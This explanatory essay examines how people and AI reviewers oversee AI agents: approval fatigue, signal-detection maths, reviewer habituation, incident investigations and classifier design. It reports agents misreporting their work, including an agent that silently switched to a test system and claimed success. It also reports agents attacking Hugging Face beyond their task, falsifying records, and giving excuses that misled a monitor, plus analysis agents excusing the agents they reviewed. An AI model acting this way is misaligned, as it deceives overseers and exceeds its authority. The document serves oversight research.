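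Summaries keep a premise but remove the detail that would show it to be false. "Supplier A is €10 cheaper per chair" is a faithful summary of the agent's conclusion, but it omits the detail about tax. The developer zhixuli0406 (2026) describes a worse case in *我讓 Claude Code 自己跑了五個月* ("I let Claude Code run by itself for five months"). After a mistake in a settings file, an agent couldn't get the credentials for the real system. It switched without warning to a fake system meant for tests, finished its work there and reported that everything was normal. None of its actions had reached the real system. The developer found out only by chance, while searching the logs for something else.

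That project had grown by about 3,400 lines of code a day over 155 days, which helps explain why one person didn't read every log. The same developer warns that agents sometimes take an empty result to mean that nothing is wrong, much like the agent that assumed a command had succeeded because it returned no output.

Compressing the context removes information for both the agent and the reader. If the software shortens the context at step 300 of the chair order and keeps only "A costs €90", the agent can't discover its mistake at step 480 by rereading its context. A reviewer can still find the footer if someone stored the full trace. But the full trace can also mislead the reviewer, because it shows everything the agent once read, including information that was no longer in its context when it made its decision.

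Pakhomov and colleagues cite earlier work in which compression silently dropped limits that had been set for the session. In their own experiment, they rewrote a single entry to hide a mistake rather than testing a compression system. Nearly two-thirds of the resulting loss came from values that the rewritten entry didn't mention, which suggests that one false entry can do damage well beyond its subject.

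Review is also harder when several agents work together, because no single trace records everything that happened. In one system that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, a manager agent passes the user's question to a team of specialists. In about a fifth of the system's failed runs, the manager passed on a garbled question or a different one. A reviewer who reads only a specialist's trace may find competent work on the question that the specialist received. To find the error, the reviewer has to compare the user's request with the manager's message.

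In 25 of the 58 failed runs in one part of the Who&When collection, a content filter at the model's provider cut off the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In labelling these 25 runs, the collection's compilers blamed a different agent in 21 of them, most often the one that browsed the web.

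## What does constant approving do to a reviewer's attention and skill?

Few people will spend five hours reading a trace, so many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. The user approves or refuses each action separately. Claude Code, Anthropic's software agent, worked like this by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began to hand most of these decisions to an automatic classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission requests. It warns of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

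Neither figure proves that users weren't paying attention. If 97% of requests deserve approval, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. More generally,

approval rate = (1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − c),

where b is the share of requests that are bad, f the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses, and c the share of bad requests that the reviewer catches. Suppose 1% of requests are bad. A reviewer who catches all of them and also refuses 6% of the harmless ones has an approval rate of 93.1%. A reviewer who catches only a tenth of them and refuses 7% of the harmless ones has an approval rate of 93.0%. The two rates are almost identical, but the second reviewer lets through nine bad requests in ten. What matters is the catch rate c, and the approval rate says very little about it.

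### How many bad requests people catch

To catch a bad request, a reviewer has to pay attention to it and also recognise what is wrong. If a reviewer attends to a share a of requests and spots a bad one with probability d when attending, the catch rate is

c = a × d.

If a = 0.3 and d = 0.8, for example, the reviewer catches 24% of bad requests. Improving one factor may not be enough, since even a display that made every fault obvious would raise the catch rate only to 30%. The formula assumes that reviewers are as likely to pay attention to a bad request as to any other. If an alarming word such as "delete" draws reviewers' attention, they will attend to bad requests more often than to others.

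A reviewer's ability to spot a fault depends partly on what the request shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' mishaps with files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the approval request was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, and the user can check that code only by opening the script. In 80 reports, actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

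Anthropic measured the catch rate directly by hiring 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. If an attentive tester would recognise such a command 80% of the time, testers were paying attention to about 17% of requests. The catch rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

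Anthropic was announcing the classifier that replaces these requests, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which probably made them less careful than usual, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Part of the decline over a session could come from differences between testers, since people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. But even if real users did twice as well, they would still miss most dangerous commands.

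### Why people miss rare faults

People miss more faults when faults are rare, even if the faults are no harder to see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners, and drivers watching for road hazards.

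The main cause seems to be a change in how much evidence people demand before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe this with signal detection theory, which separates an observer's ability to tell targets from other items (the sensitivity, d′) from the threshold for saying "target" (the criterion, c′ here). In the standard version of the theory,

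miss rate = Φ(c′ − d′/2)

false alarm rate = Φ(−c′ − d′/2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d′ = 3 and a neutral threshold of 0, an observer misses 7% of targets and raises a false alarm on 7% of the other items. Raising the threshold to 1 increases misses to 31% and cuts false alarms to 0.6%. The observer sees just as well as before, and the rise in misses is about as large as in Wolfe's experiment.

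A higher threshold can even be sensible. If a share p of items are targets, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

c′ = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′.

When 1% of items are targets and both mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold is about 1.5, and the observer misses half of the targets. A user who refuses almost nothing may therefore be responding reasonably to a stream of harmless requests. Refusing almost nothing becomes a serious mistake when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best threshold is 0 again. Deleting a company's database does far more harm than 99 needless refusals, but nothing in an ordinary working day reminds the user of that.

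People also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that no target is there. When faults are rare, reviewers can therefore become less attentive and less likely to recognise one.

Feedback also seems to matter. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on road hazards and on abnormal blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned after each trial whether they had been right. In some classification experiments without feedback, people instead counted more items as targets when targets became rare. Users of agents get a lot of feedback, because most of the commands they approve visibly do no harm, and this may well teach them to expect every command to be harmless.

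These experiments used images, and nobody has shown that the same numbers apply to commands. Older research on vigilance, the ability to keep watch for rare events, found that it tends to decline the longer a person watches. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that vigilance experiments used brief signals, whereas a screener can study an image for as long as necessary. Answering approval requests is closer to screening, since each request stays on the screen until the user responds, while watching an agent's live browser is closer to the vigilance experiments because an event may disappear within seconds.

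### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Experience with a reliable machine can weaken a person's checking in two ways. One is complacency, which means monitoring the machine less closely because it usually works. The other is automation bias, the tendency to accept the machine's output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. A complacent user doesn't read the agent's request for approval, while a user with automation bias may read it and still assume that the agent has a good reason.

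*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
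|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had all the evidence in the image, yet even the very experienced ones gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were simulated and wrong far more often than a product in clinical use should be, so the percentages don't apply to hospitals.

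A smaller experiment suggests that expertise can protect people completely from automation bias in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI findings, some of them false. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans that the AI had falsely marked as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when they saw the AI's marking. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both times. Each group accounted for only 30 readings, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on the experts.

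### Losing the skill to step in

If experience protects people, it matters whether they can still gain and keep it while an agent does the work. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of automation* (1983). Good automation leaves the operator with little to do most of the time, so they lose practice and understand less of what the system is doing. But they still have to take over when the automation fails, which tends to happen in the most difficult situations.

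Some evidence of such a loss comes from medicine. Communications of the ACM reports a 2025 study of endoscopists who routinely used AI during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies they did without AI, their detection rate for precancerous lesions fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes, such as a different mix of patients, could explain part of the fall.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper that draws on other people's work, some of which concerns agents directly. In that work, experienced developers who supervised coding agents treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Much of the other evidence concerns chatbots, aviation and medicine, or consists of developers'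 own accounts of boredom and fading attention. The paper also cites brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity while people wrote essays with a language model, but these don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

This is good evidence that people get worse at tasks they no longer do. It is weaker evidence that supervising agents is itself harmful, because none of it comes from following the same supervisors over months and measuring how many errors they catch. Reviewing might also build some skills. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collects what programmers have written online about reviewing agents' code. Some argue that people can't review what they no longer know how to build, while others say that the work makes them better at spotting subtle bugs. These are opinions rather than measurements, but both could be true if careful review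 teaches people something and skimming doesn't.

Mitchell and colleagues also speculate that if tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, agents trained on those approvals will produce more of it, making careful review even less likely. The paper doesn't demonstrate this feedback loop in a real product.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers write down their own judgment before they see the agent's, review related actions in batches, take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI. They also propose planting known errors in agents' output to test whether reviewers notice them. The paper lists these measures but does not test them, and it marks some as new proposals. It acknowledges that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

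Planted errors are a sound way to measure attention, and Anthropic's experiment with the testers used one. They may be less effective at restoring attention. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found, according to its full title, that inserted test cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

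### What happens to agents' code

Software projects record who reviewed what, so researchers can study reviewers outside the laboratory. An agent usually submits its code as a pull request, a proposed change that someone must accept before it enters the project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

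In the same projects, approval of people's code fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everyone. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval much better than the calendar date did, which counts against the idea that agents improved for all reviewers at once. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that the effect remained after allowing for the size of the code change.

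Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. But better code would also get fewer comments and more approvals, and they did not measure code quality directly. Reviewers may also have learned which agents and tasks they could trust. The study shows that people review agents' work differently as they gain experience, but it does not show that they miss more bugs.

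Some agent-written code gets no human review, though estimates of how much vary widely. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests from agents and found no recorded review for 61.4% and reviews only by AI for another 22.7%, which leaves about 16% with any visible human participation. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, people took part in reviewing 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of other people's. The low overall figure therefore seems to reflect the projects in which agents work rather than neglect of agents' code in particular. The kind of participation did differ, with instructions to an AI tool making up 26% of people's comments on agents' code and 2% of their comments on human code.

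Human review of agents' code may be increasing. Agarwal and colleagues found that over half of the agents' pull requests accepted in mid-2025 had received no human review, but that this share had fallen to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human code. However, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 44.3% of 230 pull requests accepted in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer.

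Part of the disagreement probably comes from who counts as a reviewer. Amplifying excludes the author of the pull request. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the developer who had started the agent was the only person who examined the change, compared with 21.5% for human code. Counting that developer as an independent reviewer can reverse the comparison between agents and people. The developer knows what the change was supposed to achieve, but may share the misunderstanding that went into the agent's instructions.

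The record of a review also shows little about how closely the reviewer looked. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 364 accepted pull requests by hand and found that 79.1% of them had no visible round of feedback or correction by a reviewer. Someone may have read those changes carefully and found nothing wrong, or barely looked at them.

### From approving each step to watching

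Experienced users may also be replacing approvals with another kind of oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. New users let the agent run without any approval requests in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

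Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would be sensible, since a person who no longer answers routine requests can concentrate on the few moments that matter. Users' reasons for interrupting fit this account. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But not every interruption is a caught error, since 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user already had enough help.

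The rise from 5% to 9% is also less significant than it seems. An agent that needs no approval has more opportunity to go wrong within a turn, so users need to interrupt more turns just to keep the same level of control. If experienced users' turns are longer, they may not interrupt more often per hour. The Decoder was more sceptical, arguing that these users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more. We can't tell from the data how many harmful actions went unnoticed in the other 91% of turns, so we know that people supervise agents differently but not whether the new way works better.

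### Would fewer requests restore attention?

Defenders of approval requests can argue that the problem is that reviewers get too many of them. If software approved routine actions and sent only the doubtful ones to a reviewer, the reviewer would get fewer requests, and a larger share would deserve refusal. The research on rare targets gives some reason to expect that the reviewer would then detect bad actions more reliably.

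The gain has to outweigh the bad requests that the software wrongly lets through. If s is the share of bad requests that still reach the person, the catch rate becomes

c = s × a × d.

In the earlier example, where a = 0.3 and d = 0.8, the person catches 24% of bad requests. If software passes on 90% of bad requests and the person's attention rises to 0.9, the person catches 65% of all bad requests. If attention stays at 0.3, the catch rate falls to 22%, so the software helps only if people pay more attention to the requests it passes on.

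Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission requests. This is encouraging because it suggests the same product can get both careful and automatic responses. But plans may just need changing more often, and they are easier to judge than a line of code.

The most direct test so far is less encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

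| Who decided | Average number of requests | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| An AI model allowed 8 actions and passed on the rest | 10 | 53.9% |
| The participant set rules in advance | 10.9 | about 40% |

The AI model passed all seven excessive actions on to people for approval (s = 1), so they made up 70% of the requests that its group saw. Participants still approved 46% of them. People in the group with rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan sees a gap between having a preference and committing to a rule that enforces it.

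The experiment tests judgment better than it tests fatigue. Participants in the first group spent about two and a half minutes on all 18 requests, which is hardly enough to tire anyone, so there was little lost attention to restore. Some participants may also have welcomed actions they hadn't asked for. For example, 30 of the 34 people in the first group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

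Anthropic's testers did catch fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but even at the start they caught only about 17%. Keeping people as alert as they are in the first few minutes would therefore leave most dangerous commands unblocked. But almost all the requests at the start of a session were harmless too, and a person who receives three serious requests a day might treat them quite differently, though neither experiment tested this.

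## What have incident investigations shown about relying on agents' records?

People who miss a bad request when it appears can still read the trace afterwards. Such reading should work best in an incident investigation, because the readers are experts who know that something went wrong. In 2026, investigators at two AI companies had to use agents' own records to work out how the agents had broken into outside systems.

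The larger incident began in July, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

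### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They asked how OpenAI had built this set and pointed out that it was incomplete. For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied the transcripts of every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the agents' main message board, 1,196 in all. The two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts after duplicates were removed. The investigators also had a copy of the board, with about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

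Nobody could have read all this in six days. Reading the messages alone would take 350 hours at 20 seconds each. The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If they averaged two million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed hierarchies of other agents. The agents looked for patterns and picked out short passages. The investigators chose the questions, read the selected passages, checked what they could and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. The AI analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

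This left less to read, but the analysis agents still wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR calls the agents "often-unreliable". One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice the missing data for some time, and they expect that other errors remain.

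The analysis agents also tended to take the side of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

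GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. A model from another company might have been less inclined to excuse the agents' behavior, and a commenter on LessWrong asked whether the investigators had been allowed to use one.

METR believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but also that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without those agents. Both claims seem right, and they imply that some findings deserve more trust than others. The best supported are those that a small check can test. For instance, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this they concluded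 that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it, because many had gaps. A sample of 100 can estimate shares that high to within a few percentage points. There is no comparable check for an account of why one agent did something when it is based on passages that another agent selected.

### Records that the agents could change

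Investigators found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All of these falsifications were small tests and easy to spot. More convincing ones would have been harder to find, so the true share may well be higher.

A record that the agent can alter is not an external check on that agent. The formula for the value of a passing test shows how much evidence such a record still provides. Suppose a well-behaved agent always leaves a clean record, and a misbehaving one leaves a clean record with probability h. A clean record then multiplies the odds of good behaviour by

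P(clean | good behaviour) / P(clean | misbehaviour) = 1 / h.

If an agent can hide 5% of its misdeeds, a clean record multiplies the odds that it did nothing wrong by 20. If it can hide half of them, the factor is 2, and if it can hide all of them, a clean record is no evidence at all. The investigators could not directly measure how much the agent could hide. They argue that an agent able to erase every sign of its tampering would probably have left traces of partly successful attempts first, and they found none. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the same records.

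The copy of the message board had a similar weakness, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted the board. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw them succeed. It considers significant tampering unlikely but can't rule it out.

Hugging Face's own records didn't pass through OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face reported cutting the agents off on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. It also counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026). These outside records were better evidence of what the agents did than the agents' own record, but much weaker evidence of why they did it. The agents' own record was the only direct source on their motives. The Decoder describes the goal as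 stealing test solutions, but the METR and Redwood investigators, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most of them mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

### Who chooses the records

Accurate records can still mislead if the company under investigation decides which ones to hand over. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed to seven questions. This scope excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July, how the behaviour had arisen, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI had also shut down the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, and said that its own researchers could no longer use it either. The investigators therefore could not query the model or rerun it from edited transcripts, as Anthropic did with its models.

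OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version. OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not check its claims.

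Critics objected to these terms more than to the work. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one commenter argued that the report shouldn't be called independent, since the investigators' access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. In AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former OpenAI employee, rejects the idea that trade secrets justify such limits and points out that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony.

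The investigators see the exercise as an excellent precedent. They took no payment apart from the credits, and OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data when they found the first sets inadequate. They say in their opening statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. But they also acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims.

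The critics are right that this falls well short of how an air-crash investigator works. But their objections mostly concern what the investigators couldn't examine, and give little reason to doubt what they found. OpenAI had no motive to invent the claim that hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack, since it damages the company. The lack of findings about June or late July, though, is not evidence that little happened then.

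Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms for a METR investigation of the four Claude break-ins. METR has eight weeks, which the two can agree to extend. It also gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who may share confidential information. Preparing for this investigation had already exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search.

### From 141,000 transcripts to 481 million

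In July, Anthropic had an AI agent search for security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and scanned about 141,000 transcripts. It found three incidents. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR came across a set the search had missed, in which Claude also had internet access, and found a fourth incident there. The problem seems to have been the choice of what to search, so reading the 141,000 transcripts more carefully might not have helped.

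Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with security, and went through them in two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million for incidents.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 4,000 working years to review the full set and about 77 to review the flagged part, so people could read only a tiny fraction of either.

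The search finds an incident only if both stages catch it, so their catch rates multiply, as with the filtered approval requests. If each stage catches 95% of the incidents that reach it, the search finds about 90%. Finding four known incidents again is only limited evidence that the overall rate is high, because a search that catches 70% of incidents would find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴) if the four were independent. They weren't independent, because all four came from tests built by the same outside firm. Anthropic also already knew what they looked like, and an unfamiliar kind of incident could be easier to miss.

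Random checks by people would help with some of this. A person can read a sample of the flagged transcripts to see whether Claude judged them sensibly, and a sample of the rejected ones to see whether the first stage overlooks obvious internet access. But random samples usually miss rare cases, as with the invoices. The four incidents consisted of only seven runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts, so a random sample of 100,000 would have a 0.15% chance of including any of them.

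Testing the search itself is a more promising approach. Staff could plant transcripts of invented incidents, including unfamiliar ones, and count how many remain after each stage. They could also compare the list of searched transcripts with the network records of the machines that ran the tests. This external check would show which runs had reached the internet, and it might have caught the gap in July.

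Anthropic also relied heavily on AI graders in its experiments on the incidents. Its researchers designed the graders and read outputs the graders flagged, but could not check everything. Reading flagged outputs reveals false alarms, but someone also has to read unflagged outputs to find what the graders missed.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Its evidence was the models' chains of thought, the reasoning text they write before acting, in which they regularly described the internet as simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

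Part of the reason was that, in the replays, Claude Mythos 5 went ahead just as often when the signs of a real system were stronger. The model also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic's question came as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% normally. When it acknowledged some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it then said that the environment was certainly simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or scale back. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%, although it had received no new evidence.

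Anthropic infers that at least one of the two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. That may be too strong, because a model without a settled belief could answer different questions differently without misreporting anything. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words gave weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, but these tools can produce false descriptions. What the model believed is still unknown, and the July explanation was wrong to treat the question as settled.

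A chain of thought is best treated as testimony from the party under investigation. A model may write "this is a simulation" because the evidence supports it, or because that conclusion lets it continue with the task. The sentence is likely in both cases, so it does little to show which is true. The agents in the OpenAI incident wrote openly about faking evidence for the scorer and recognised that the attack was outside their task. They had little apparent reason to write this if it weren't true. Incriminating passages therefore deserve a good deal of weight, and excuses deserve very little. A lack of incriminating passages doesn't clear a model, since models don't write down everything that influences them.

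A model's excuses can mislead an AI monitor. Anthropic tested newer monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or serious recklessness. They would have caught the other incidents tested but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. Anthropic's staff had reached much the same conclusion from the same text in July.

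*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes between two properties of reasoning text. The text is faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the model's behaviour, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect misconduct. Mythos 5's reasoning text was a poor guide to why the model continued, but a reader who discounted the talk of simulation could clearly see the plan to publish harmful software. Anthropic still trusts reasoning text and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

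### Will the reasoning stay readable?

This assumes that models keep writing their reasoning in a form people can read. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues judged in *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, that chains of thought were the most informative source for monitoring but were under significant pressure. In the report, which is based partly on interviews with 25 experts, they found more than twenty ways oversight of AI systems could get worse. They concluded that newer methods, such as examining a model's internal activity, weren't ready to make up for the loss. Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, considers present oversight fairly decent because people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehave, but thinks that we may be "playing on easy-mode".

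UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) describes several disagreements among the experts. One was whether "latent reasoning", in which a model reasons entirely in its internal state and writes nothing down, will replace written reasoning. If it does, investigators will lose the kind of text that both of these investigations relied on. That loss would matter less if it is enough to monitor agents' actions and block or reverse suspicious ones, but the experts disagreed about that too. Taylor and colleagues call monitoring actions alone a minimum, useful when the harmful action is obviously incriminating but insufficient by itself. The experts also disagreed about whether training models to be honest or to reason more openly would still work outside the training environment.

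Evidence since May suggests that some of the decline has begun. OpenAI and the Institute found that OpenAI's Astra model is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without a chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes in one (cited in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) concludes that frontier models are becoming harder to evaluate by their reasoning.

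Developers can slow this somewhat. Taylor and colleagues recommend that they keep the most informative and fragile sources out of training, and store logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. Training on reasoning text is risky because a model rewarded for finishing tasks and penalised for writing about cheating does best by cheating without writing about it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that a separate training phase that rewards only readable reasoning, and not the task, would avoid this problem. The idea is plausible, but the commenter had no experiment to support it.

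Another commenter there had compared excerpts from recent and older models and found the newer reasoning denser but not very different. The commenter didn't expect models to abandon natural language within a year, and worried more about groups of agents spreading their misconduct so thinly that no single transcript contains clear evidence of it. Someone replied that most of the Hugging Face transcripts would have alarmed any knowledgeable person who read one. The commenter largely agreed about that incident, but feared that with more capable agents, researchers would need an investigation on the scale of METR's just to find out what was going on.

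## Can AI systems read the traces on people's behalf?

METR's investigators got through about 1,300 transcripts in six days only because AI systems did most of the reading. Companies now also use AI reviewers in everyday oversight. Some of these reviewers screen an agent's actions before they run, while others search stored traces for a particular behaviour or check finished work. How much a reviewer catches depends partly on how capable the model is, but the evidence it receives can matter just as much.

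### Screening actions before they run

In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model called a classifier answers most of the approval requests that users had been accepting 93% of the time. Anthropic sorts the agent's actions into three groups:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check, as do most actions that the user has specifically allowed.
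2. Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because version control keeps a record that the user can review.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most commands and requests to outside services.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the verdict is "allow", the action runs. If not, the classifier evaluates the action again, this time writing out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

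The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own text so the agent can't argue for an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, since a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an outsider (a separate program scans for those). Without those results, if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. But the classifier did worse in Anthropic's tests when it received the extra text. When it received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

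| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic staff's sessions: share blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had allowed: share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send private data outside: share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Still, the classifier did much better than Anthropic's testers, who saw different commands and of whom 13.6% refused a dangerous one. The tested version of the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

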